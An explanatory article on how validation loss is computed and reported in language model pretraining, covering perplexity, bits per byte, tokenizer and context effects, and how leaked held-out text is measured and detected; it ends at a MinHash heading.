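# Validation loss in language model pretraining and the choice of held-out text

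## What validation loss measures

Validation loss is the average error that a language model makes in predicting text its developers kept out of its training data. A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers convert the probability the model gave to the actual next piece into a penalty, then average the penalties over many positions. A lower average means better prediction. They repeat the measurement throughout a training run because it takes little compute and nobody has to write questions or grade answers. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, credit perplexity, a common way of reporting the loss, to work by Jelinek and colleagues in 1977.

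### Tokens, pretraining and web text

A fixed procedure, the tokenizer, cuts every text into pieces called tokens. A token is often a whole word and sometimes part of a rarer one. The usual way to build a tokenizer is to start from single bytes and repeatedly merge the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, commonly between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. The tokenizer of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 100,278 tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that each of them covers 4.79 characters of English web text on average.

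The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-token prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". Its toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A real model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write text, the program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and predicts again.

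Models learn to predict the next token in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Pretraining needs no human labels because the text itself contains the correct next token. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The next prediction is then based on the true text, even if the model gave a different token the highest probability. The loss is measured the same way, except that the weights stay fixed. It therefore measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote, and does not directly measure the quality of text the model would write on its own.

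A base model has had only pretraining. It continues text, but developers have not yet trained it to answer questions or follow requests. In post-training, they train it further on instructions paired with good responses, then use reinforcement learning or similar methods to favour responses that people prefer or solutions that pass a check. In Raschka's (2026) rough division in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Validation loss measures progress in pretraining. Once post-training has begun, developers want probabilities that yield useful responses rather than those that best fit web pages, and a model may improve at the first while getting worse at the second.

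Most pretraining text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit, downloads public web pages and gives the copies away. Its archive holds over 300 billion pages. One crawl, from 6 to 19 November 2026, collected 2.20 billion pages, or 382.14 tebibytes of uncompressed content, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Corpus builders filter this text heavily. Jurafsky and Martin report that C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, was made by removing duplicates, code and sentences containing words on a blocklist from Common Crawl text. They report that it has 156 billion tokens of English, in large part from patents, Wikipedia and news sites. Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, combines web text with academic papers, code, books and social media.

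### Cross-entropy and perplexity

The penalty at each position is the cross-entropy between two probability distributions over the vocabulary, the model's and the correct one. In a finished text the correct distribution is trivial. The token that stands on the page has probability 1 and all others have 0, so every term of the cross-entropy sum but one vanishes, and what remains is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true token. For a text of T tokens the loss is the average:

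loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first true token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on, each with all the earlier text as context. The loss is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Raschka explains the computation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model gives the four words the following probabilities, invented here for the arithmetic.

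| True token | Context | Probability p | Loss, −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | start of text | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| really | I | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| like | I really | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| chocolate | I really like | 0.01 | 4.605 |

The four losses add up to 12.206 nats, an average of 3.05 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, e^3.05, or about 21. This means the model predicts this sentence as well, on average, as if it were choosing at random among 21 equally likely tokens at each step. A model that gave the same probability to each of OLMo's 100,278 tokens would have a perplexity of 100,278 and a loss of 11.5 nats per token on any text. Because the average loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, some writers call it log-perplexity.

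If the model raises its probability for "chocolate" to 0.04 and its other predictions stay the same, the average falls to 2.70 nats and the perplexity to about 15. The logarithm makes the loss small for near-misses and large for confident errors. A true token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the total, one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61, and one with probability one in a million adds 13.8, as much as twenty tokens with probability 0.5.

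Validation loss is an average over tokens whose individual losses can differ widely. Scheibner and colleagues found that, in C4 text, the model could predict a larger share of tokens almost with certainty when the context was longer. Those tokens add almost nothing to the loss, so much of the loss comes from a limited number of hard tokens. The loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer and harder predictions, which raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse. Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers therefore divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes.

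### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, and the loss measures both. Arithmetic coding, which Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) describe step by step in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, turns the model's predictions into a compressed code. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the true token, divides that part among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. For the chocolate sentence, the final interval has a width of 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.000005, and any number inside it identifies the sentence. Writing such a number takes roughly log₂(1/0.000005) = 17.6 bits, which is the summed loss of 12.206 nats converted into bits. According to a bound in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*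 (2026), the practical code exceeds this ideal by at most 2 bits for the whole text. Ordinary storage, at 8 bits per character, takes 184 bits. A model that gave the true tokens higher probabilities would leave a wider final interval and need fewer bits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover every word.

Delétang and colleagues tried this on the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The common program gzip shrank the file to 32.3% of its original size, and Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, shrank it to 8.9%. The 8.9% excludes the model itself, which the receiver also needs. With the weights included, the total is 1,408.9% of the original size. Pretraining corpora also usually include Wikipedia, so the 8.9% may partly reflect recall of pages from training. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) addresses both problems by counting the decoder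 and a small set of starting weights, including anything memorised in them, towards the compressed size. It compressed the same billion bytes to 105.39 million. The network keeps learning as it processes the file, and the decoder repeats the same learning, so most of the weights don't need to be sent.

### Why the loss never reaches zero

No model can reach zero loss on new text, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine what a writer will write next. The next token is almost certain after "The square root of 4 is", but many names could follow "My sister's name is". The best any model can do in the second case is to give each name a probability in proportion to how often it follows.

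Suppose two continuations are equally likely. A model that assigns each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whichever one occurs. A model that assigns 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other has a loss of 0.11 nats half the time and 2.30 nats the other half, which averages 1.20. The even split gives the lowest possible average loss, so no model can average below 0.69 nats in this case.

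In general the expected loss is a sum of two parts:

expected loss = entropy of the text given its context + mismatch between the model and the true distribution

Validation loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Training can reduce only the mismatch, which is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so the entropy is the irreducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) bases its scaling law on this sum, with more parameters and data reducing the mismatch but leaving the entropy unchanged. More context can lower the entropy, however. For example, the name of a character's sister is much easier to predict if it appears three pages earlier and the model has access to those pages.

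Nobody knows the true entropy of real text, which is the lowest average loss a model can reach. Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of English passages and inferred from the results that the entropy per character levels off at around 100 characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues ran the same test on four language models. A model's average code length can't be lower than the true entropy, so each measurement gives an upper bound on that entropy. On C4 text, the bound kept falling up to about 10,000 characters of context, the longest they tested. Code lengths for poetry were clearly greater and seemed to level off. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether such differences come from the genres themselves or from how much of each genre was in the models' training data.

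Other researchers estimate the floor by fitting a curve to the losses of published models and extending it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses this method to estimate a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model it measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638, so if the estimate is right, only about 7% of that loss could still be removed. I would not rely on the 7%, and the paper doesn't either, since it also runs its analysis with 0.638 as the assumed floor. The estimate is also for contexts of 512 bytes, and the results on long contexts suggest that the floor for a whole document is lower.

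### Training, validation and test text

To measure how well a model predicts, developers divide their text into three parts. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights using only the training text. Developers consult the loss on the validation text when they choose the model's size, data mixture or length of training, and each choice fits the design a little more closely to that text. Careful evaluators therefore keep a third part, the test text, and use it only once or a few times, after making all these choices. The benchmark of Magnusson and colleagues has separate validation and test samples for each of its 546 domains, or kinds of text. In everyday pretraining, developers commonly just set aside part of the training corpus and track the loss on it.

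Held-out text must be kept separate from training text because a model can score well on a text either by remembering it or by predicting it. A program that merely stored its training corpus and looked up each continuation could give probability 1 to every token in the corpus, for a training loss of zero. This is below the irreducible loss because the stored text holds no uncertainty for the program. With a new sentence, the program would have nothing to look up. Real models learn grammar, facts and habits of style that carry over to new text, but they also memorise passages, especially those that recur often. Loss on held-out text reflects only what carries over, provided the text really is unseen. If copies of the held-out documents get into the training corpus, a fault known as leakage, the loss can drop without the model getting better at predicting new text.

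Validation loss depends on what kind of text is held out, as well as on whether that text was kept out of training. Delétang and colleagues trained a small model on a tenth of their Wikipedia file. It compressed the whole file to 17.0% of its size, but expanded a set of photographs to 215.8% of theirs. Even when the text is well chosen, it is a separate question what a lower loss implies about ability. Raschka points out that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds that it tracks perceived performance remarkably well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further and proposes the measure as a common yardstick for AI developers and a basis for shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own record of losses on a fixed sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting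 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, count 13 models in that record. Whether the measure is suitable for the uses Pachocki proposes depends on how closely better prediction of held-out text is correlated with the ability to do other things.

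## How the evaluation procedure changes the number

One model can have different losses on the same text, because the evaluator chooses the unit to average over, how much earlier text the model can use for each prediction, how to divide long documents and how many documents to score. These choices can change the result as much as a real improvement in the model would.

### Bits per byte

Losses per token aren't comparable between tokenizers. The simplest example is an untrained model, which gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of about 1/V and so has a loss of about ln V. That is 6.9 nats for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 11.5 nats for OLMo 2's vocabulary of 100,278, although neither model has learned anything.

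The length of a text in bytes, by contrast, is the same for every tokenizer. Computers store an English letter as one byte and many other characters as two to four. If a text has T tokens and B bytes, a model with a loss of L nats per token has a total loss of L × T nats. Dividing by ln 2 converts this total to bits, and dividing by B spreads it over the bytes:

bits per byte = (L × T) / (ln 2 × B) = L / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

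The table applies the formula to two invented models and a text of 22,000 bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Tokens in the text | 5,000 | 4,400 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Total loss (nats) | 14,000 | 13,640 |
| Bits per byte | 0.918 | 0.894 |

Model B has the higher loss per token but predicts the text better. Its tokens are longer and harder to predict, but there are 600 fewer of them. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula on a validation set of 18,523 documents from the training of OLMo 3, an open model.

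Longer tokens don't lower the bits per byte by themselves. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed a contest that OpenAI held in spring 2026 for the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes. Contestants who enlarged the vocabulary from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens increased the average token length from about 2.4 to 3.7 bytes. This would have cut the bits per byte by 35% if the loss per token had stayed the same, but that loss rose, so the actual gain was smaller.

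### What remains of the tokenizer's effect

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, though many papers call it independent. It fails the same test as the loss per token, since untrained models with different tokenizers get different values. An untrained model's bits per byte are log₂ V divided by the bytes per token, and both quantities grow with the vocabulary, but not in proportion. A model that reads single bytes starts at 8 bits per byte, while a model with the OLMo 2 tokenizer, which averages 4.79 characters per token, starts at about 3.5. The second model starts lower because frequent letter sequences are single tokens, so a uniform guess over its vocabulary gives ordinary text a higher probability than a uniform guess over bytes does.

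On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found the lowest starting loss at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. In other languages, the vocabulary size with the lowest starting loss ranged from 504 tokens for Hindi to 117,000 for Russian, and for Chinese they found no minimum at sizes up to 1.05 million. The starting loss also depends on how the vocabulary is built. Two published English tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each, one of which can merge across word boundaries, differ by 0.88 bits per byte before training.

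No better formula can remove the problem entirely. Schaeffer and Koyejo list three properties that one would want in a metric:

- With the tokenizer fixed, only the true distribution of text gets the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models tie, whatever their tokenizers.

They prove that no metric can have all three properties when untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions. Suppose the text follows the distribution predicted by an untrained model A, and an untrained model B with a different tokenizer predicts a different distribution. A third model can use A's tokenizer and make the same predictions as B. A scores better than this third model by the first property, and the third model scores the same as B by the second, since their predictions are identical. A therefore scores better than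 B, which violates the third property, that untrained models tie. Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score would make untrained models tie, but two models with identical predictions could then get different scores.

An advantage before training may not last through training, so the results for trained models matter more. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. They compared each version's bits per byte on a benchmark's text with its score on that benchmark. A strong link would give a correlation close to −1, but the correlation was −0.30 on grade-school mathematics and +0.02 on a test of grammar. These figures probably understate the link somewhat, because scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs. However,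 the grammar test had the least noise and still showed the weakest correlation. In a separate analysis of multiple-choice questions, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers came from the total probability a model gave to the listed answers, whereas accuracy depends only on which of those answers is most probable.

Bits per byte also leaves out some of the probability that a model gives to the text. With a vocabulary of a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, a model can write "cab" in four ways: as one token, as c-ab, as ca-b or letter by letter. The true probability of "cab" is the sum over all four, but evaluators score only the split that the tokenizer produces. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, estimated the full sum by sampling. For a model trained on news, using the full sum lowered the perplexity on scientific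 abstracts by up to 1.9%, a reduction of about 0.4% in the loss. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found gaps in the loss that were mostly below 0.5% but rose to 2% on transcripts of speeches. The omission is usually too small to matter unless the two models being compared have very close losses.

The safest course is to keep the tokenizer the same. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) argues that the tokenizer is part of the model, and that even scores per word or per character are comparable only between models that share a tokenizer. Paloma, the benchmark of Magnusson and colleagues, uses the vocabulary of the open model GPT-NeoX-20B, with three added tokens, as its standard. For models already trained with a different vocabulary, it uses bits per byte. A fixed vocabulary is impractical for companies that change tokenizers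 between model generations, which is one reason to read long records such as OpenAI's with care.

### Context length and long documents

More context makes tokens easier to predict, but a model can read only as many tokens at once as fit in its context window, so evaluators have to split longer documents. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a 2,048-token window. The simple method cuts the document into two full chunks and a remainder of 404 tokens, and scores each separately. The model then has to predict token 2,049 from token 2,048 alone, although over 2,000 tokens come before it in the document.

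Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, named this the "early token curse" and measured it. They trained one architecture with several input lengths and scored each model on Wikipedia articles, both in separate chunks and with a window that slides forward one token at a time. The sliding window gives nearly every token the longest context the model can use.

| Input length (tokens) | Perplexity, separate chunks | Perplexity, sliding window |
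|---|---|---|
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 |
| 512 | 20.10 | 18.41 |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 |

Evaluating on separate chunks makes the 3,072-token model seem far better than the 128-token one. A sliding window removes about 60% of that gap, measured in nats, and nearly all of the gap between the 1,024-token and 3,072-token models. Much of the apparent benefit of long inputs therefore came from having fewer chunk beginnings. The effect is weaker for today's much longer windows because a smaller share of tokens is near the start of a window.

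A sliding window takes more compute because the model reads the same tokens repeatedly. Evaluators can avoid most of this extra compute by moving the window in larger steps. For the 3,072-token model, steps of 512 tokens gave the same perplexity as steps of one and ran 500 times faster. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) moves the window by a quarter of its length, so every token scored after the first window has at least three quarters of a window of context. Biderman and colleagues' widely used evaluation software scores text in separate chunks because this takes less compute, and Paloma does the same.

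In OpenAI's contest, the baseline program scored separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. Contestants switched to a window that moved 64 tokens at a time, which gave each scored token at least 960 tokens of context after the first window. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that this lowered the result by 0.032 bits per byte with the model unchanged. That is equal to about a fifth of the total improvement in the contest, where the best verified result fell from 1.2244 to 1.058. Some contestants also trained the model on each piece of validation text after scoring it. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, such entries "pushed the boundary between model improvement and evaluation strategy". The organisers allowed them after careful review.

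Some evaluators drop the end of a long document instead of scoring it in pieces. In its main test, *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) keeps at most 3,584 tokens of each document under each model's own tokenizer. That is about 15,800 bytes for a tokenizer that averages 4.4 bytes per token and 17,900 for one that averages 5.0, so two models may be scored on different amounts of text. For its long-context test, the same paper cuts documents by bytes and divides each token's loss equally among the token's bytes, so that it can compare models at the same positions in the text.

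### Separate and packed documents

Developers usually pack training documents by joining them end to end and cutting the result into sequences of equal length. Using the same format for validation is convenient, but a sequence may then begin in the middle of one document and continue into an unrelated one. The model therefore makes many predictions with text from other documents in its context. If those documents come from the same domain as the one being predicted, the model can infer the domain's style and vocabulary from them.

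Magnusson and colleagues measured the perplexity of Pythia 1.4B on C4 text, with documents either packed together or scored separately. Early in training, perplexity was about 43 with separate documents and between 77 and 95 with packed ones, depending on the sample size. At the end of training, it was about 16 with separate documents and between 15 and 20 with packed ones. The packed results also varied far more between samples. With 40 million tokens at the end of training, the standard deviation was 3.25 for packed documents and 0.03 for separate ones. Part of this difference may come from the sampling, because the researchers drew new random samples for every packed measurement but reused the same four for the separate ones. They call the evidence preliminary. Paloma scores each document separately, which they also consider closer to how people use models.

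Developers can pack several documents into one sequence and still process each separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sequences of 16,000 tokens in which each token has access only to earlier tokens of its own document. The developers also leave the first token of every new document out of the loss, since nothing precedes it, which changes the average slightly. If the first token of a 500-token document has a loss of 8 nats and the others average 2.8, including it raises the document's average loss by 0.01 nats.

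### Averages over tokens, documents and domains

Suppose a validation set has one document of 9,900 tokens with a loss of 2.0 nats per token, and another of 100 tokens with a loss of 4.0. The average over all tokens is 2.02 nats. Averaging within each document first, and then over the two documents, gives 3.0. Biderman and colleagues average over tokens. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) does too, because the number of scored tokens varies widely between its documents. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) gives every document the same weight. Its formula for perplexity has no exponential, so its figures would be losses by the usual definition.

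Researchers can average loss over tokens to estimate how many bits a whole collection would take, or over documents to estimate how well a model predicts a typical document. The appropriate weights for domains also depend on the question. Paloma samples equal amounts of text from each domain within a source so that small domains are represented. Researchers can calculate the loss for another mixture by multiplying each domain's loss by its share of the tokens in that mixture and adding the results. If the losses in two domains are 2.0 and 3.0 nats, an equal mixture gives 2.5 nats, and a mixture with 90% of its tokens from the first domain gives 2.1.

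### Sample size

A validation set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind of text would give a slightly different loss. To measure this variation, Magnusson and colleagues scored checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B on 20 random samples of C4 at each of several sizes. The variance of the perplexity fell in inverse proportion to the sample size, so a sample ten times as large cuts the standard deviation to about a third. The variation also shrank as the model trained.

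Based on these results, they set targets of about 1 million tokens per source and 100,000 per domain for each of the validation and test sets. At these sizes, they expected a standard deviation below one point of perplexity, even early in training for sources and by the end of training for domains. One point is a lot for a close comparison, because it equals about 0.06 nats at a perplexity of 16. For the fully trained model, their measurements with separate documents had a standard deviation of 0.11 points at 4 million tokens, which scales to roughly 0.014 nats at 1 million and 0.04 nats at 100,000. A difference of 0.02 nats in a single domain could therefore easily be chance if each model were scored on its own sample.

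Scoring both models on the same documents removes much of this error, because a sample that happens to be hard usually raises both losses. But it doesn't make a narrow sample representative. Paloma's targets are based on one corpus and one family of models, and a sample with many tokens can still contain few documents. Magnusson and colleagues point out that some domains, especially books, consist of only dozens of documents. A hundred thousand tokens from a few long books cover much less variety than the same number from hundreds of short posts.

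### When two losses are comparable

A difference between two models' losses comes from the models themselves only if the evaluators scored exactly the same text and gave both models the same access to earlier text, unless they want to test the effect of a longer context. They must also handle document boundaries and first tokens in the same way, average the losses in the same way, and either keep both models' weights fixed during evaluation or let both adapt under the same rules. If the models use different tokenizers, the evaluators have to compare bits per byte, and the result applies to each model together with its tokenizer.

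The difference in loss between two models must also be larger than the sampling error. Evaluators can check this by drawing documents at random from the validation set many times, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the difference each time. If its sign often changes, the set is too small to rank the models. Biderman and colleagues advise against copying results from other papers unless the evaluator can verify that the same code produced them. For validation loss, this means evaluating both models with the same code on the same files.

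## How leaked text distorts validation loss, and how it is found and removed

Leakage lowers the validation loss because the model partly recalls the leaked text instead of predicting it. Leakage is hard to avoid in web corpora because sites copy each other's articles and generate thousands of pages from one template. A document that developers hold out at random may therefore have a copy or near-copy in the training data.

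### The size of the distortion

Suppose a share f of the tokens in a validation set has leaked. If the model's average loss is L on the clean tokens and L′ on the leaked ones, then:

measured loss = (1 − f)L + fL′

Suppose a fraction f of the validation tokens is leaked, and the model's loss is L′ on those tokens and L on the rest. If the leaked text is otherwise as hard to predict as the rest, the measured loss is too low by f × (L − L′). Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that 1.38% of the tokens in C4's validation set belonged to passages that also occurred in its training set. With that fraction, if L is 2.8 nats and recall lowers the loss on leaked tokens by 1 nat, the measured loss is 0.9862 × 2.8 + 0.0138 × 1.8 = 2.786 nats, about 0.014 too low. Even zero loss on every leaked token would lower the result by only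 0.039 nats.

These amounts are small, but so are many of the differences that developers want to detect. An error of 0.014 nats is about as large as the chance variation between samples of a million C4 tokens, and it doesn't shrink when the sample grows.

Leakage cancels out of a comparison only if both models gain equally from it. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.800 nats on new text and model B has 2.805. Memorization lowers the loss on leaked tokens by 0.2 nats for A and by 1.5 for B. If 1.38% of the validation tokens are leaked, the measured losses are 2.797 for A and 2.784 for B, so B appears better although it predicts new text worse.

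### Leakage in four datasets

Lee and colleagues searched four English datasets then in use and found that all four validation sets overlapped with their training sets. The datasets included RealNews, which contains news articles from the web; LM1B, which consists of single sentences of news commentary; and Wiki-40B, a cleaned copy of Wikipedia.

| Dataset | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in training | Validation tokens in a 50-token passage also found in training |
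|---|---|---|
| C4 | 4.60% | 1.38% |
| RealNews | 14.35% | 3.37% |
| LM1B | 4.92% | 0.019% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.72% | 0.67% |

The two measures differ most for LM1B because 90% of its examples are too short to contain a 50-token match. In C4, one 61-word passage about wedding design occurred 61,036 times in the training set and 61 times in the validation set. That ratio of about 1,000 to 1 is what we would expect from a random split.

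The builders of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove duplicates. For C4, they removed repeated paragraphs, which misses a repeated passage if the rest of its paragraph differs. For RealNews, they compared only the first 100 characters of each article, so the same story counted as two articles if one site began it with a town's name and another with "(AP)". Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was computer-generated, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates.

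Lee and colleagues also compared how three published models performed on validation examples that had a near-duplicate in the training data and on those that did not. The last column gives the difference in nats.

| Model and dataset | Perplexity, full validation set | Perplexity, unique examples | Perplexity, duplicated examples | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, LM1B | 21.77 | 23.58 | 10.11 | 0.85 |
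| GROVER-Base, RealNews | 15.44 | 15.73 | 13.77 | 0.13 |
| GROVER-XL, RealNews | 9.15 | 9.45 | 7.68 | 0.21 |

The formula fits the two GROVER models well. With f = 14.35%, it predicts that duplicates lower the loss on the full set by 0.019 nats for GROVER-Base and 0.030 for GROVER-XL. The measured reductions are 0.019 and 0.032. Duplicates lower the larger model's loss more, so leakage slightly exaggerates the benefit of model size.

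Part of the difference could arise because duplicated text is easier to predict. An advertisement made from a template is more predictable than an essay, even for a model whose training data contains no copy of it. Lee and colleagues trained models of 110 million and 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. On the duplicated validation examples, the models trained on deduplicated text had clearly higher perplexity than those trained on the original. On the unique examples, the smaller models all had similar perplexity. Since every model was scored on the same text, the gap on the duplicated examples must come from recall, not from easier text.

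The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the original C4 also copied more of its training data when it generated text without a prompt. Over 1% of the tokens it generated were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from that data, about ten times the share for the models trained on deduplicated text. Lee and colleagues warn that leaked text in a validation set biases developers towards models and training settings that overfit, as in the example of models A and B.

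### Repeated exposure and later forgetting

The drop from L to L′ depends on how often the model trained on the leaked text and how much other text it trained on afterwards. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions with their answers into web text at random positions and trained models from scratch. They kept 10,000 similar questions out of training for comparison. Each model below was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the best ratio for a fixed amount of compute according to the Chinchilla scaling law.

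| Parameters | Accuracy, questions never in training | 4 exposures | 12 exposures | 144 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

More training on other text reduces the effect. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 exposures raised accuracy by 18 percentage points at twice the Chinchilla amount of text. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the researchers could no longer distinguish the gain from chance.

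To see how the effect fades, they inserted questions only during the second Chinchilla-sized portion of a run and tracked the loss on these and the comparison questions. The gap in loss peaked at the end of that portion and then narrowed. After five more portions, the difference in accuracy was gone, even for questions that had appeared 144 times. When the model was instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the second portion, the gap in loss settled above zero. New text is therefore important for forgetting, and a run that deliberately repeats its data may retain more of the leaked text.

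Questions whose copies were spaced evenly through training had a stronger effect than questions whose copies were clustered at the beginning or end. Shuffling a corpus is likely to spread copies of a web template evenly too.

One cause of forgetting is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − γλ before adding the new update. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.99997, so after 100,000 steps only about 5% of an update's direct contribution is left. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this calculation implies. Bordt and colleagues used the calculation to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. These estimates are extrapolated from training settings, since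 nobody repeated those runs with leaked text.

Researchers exposed an OLMo-7B checkpoint four times to each of four benchmarks and then continued training it. The exposure raised accuracy by 17 points on average. Training for another 13% of the remaining run removed 87% of that gain.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found similar forgetting in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. Four exposures raised accuracy by about one point, and 144 exposures raised it by 19. They also tracked the loss on single batches of ordinary training text. The loss dropped when the model trained on the batch, reached its lowest point about 25 steps later, and then climbed back to the level of a model that had never trained on that batch. But in a separate test with benchmark questions inserted early in the run, the effect of 144 exposures was still statistically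 detectable at the end.

The number of times a model sees a leaked test set is the number of copies in the corpus multiplied by the number of passes through the corpus. *Data Contamination* (2022) found that models exploited leaked items to a similar degree whether they saw ten copies over five passes or about fifty copies in one pass. They exploited the items less with ten copies and one pass.

One copy of a document early in a long run therefore probably distorts validation loss very little, while the effect of a passage with 61,036 copies is unlikely to fade. The share of leaked tokens alone can thus overstate or understate the problem. Most of the forgetting results concern benchmark questions, and Bordt and colleagues warn that random strings or uniquely identifying text may behave differently. Accuracy can also return to normal while a small gap in loss remains, because a model's most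 probable answer can stay the same when its probabilities shift.

### Shared n-grams

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. To find leaks with n-grams, a developer stores every run of, say, 13 words from the held-out text in a lookup table. A program then checks every 13-word run in each training document against the table and flags the document if any run matches. According to Lee and colleagues, GPT-3's developers used 13-grams this way to remove training text that overlapped with their benchmarks.

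The method is still in use. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used the 13-word rule to check DCLM, a filtered web corpus with 630 million documents, against an index of 303,139 benchmark items. It removed about 820,000 documents (0.13%) and trained new models on the rest.

The choice of n is a compromise. Short runs match by accident because many phrases are common, and long runs miss copies with small changes. A 100-word passage has 88 overlapping 13-word runs. Replacing every 13th word changes only seven words but breaks all 88 runs, so the passage goes undetected with 93% of its words unchanged.

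The matching rule also affects how much leakage is reported. OpenAI's researchers looked for shared 8-grams and found that 13.2% of LM1B's test set overlapped with its training set. Lee and colleagues used stricter rules and found far less overlap in the validation set, where 4.92% of examples were near-duplicates of training examples and 0.019% of tokens were in duplicated text.

### Suffix arrays

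A suffix array finds repeated passages of any length without comparing every document with every other, which would take far too long for a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents. To build the array, a program joins all the documents into one long sequence, sorts every suffix (the text from a given position to the end) alphabetically, and stores only the suffixes' starting positions.

For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so the array of their starting positions is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. The suffixes "ana" and "anana" are neighbours because they begin with the same three letters. Similarly, if a passage is repeated in a corpus, the suffixes that start with it are sorted together. The program can therefore find repeats in one pass through the list by measuring how many tokens adjacent suffixes share at the start.

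When two documents shared a passage of at least 50 consecutive tokens, Lee and colleagues removed it from one of them. Matches shorter than ten tokens were common, but the researchers found no accidental matches when they checked 25-token matches by hand, so they doubled that length to leave a wide margin. The rule removed 7.18% of C4's training tokens. Building the array for C4's 350 gigabytes took under 12 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores.

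Indexes of larger corpora need much more storage. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) built an index of FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in 53.8 hours. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes, but 95% of exact searches finish within 0.34 milliseconds.

### MinHash

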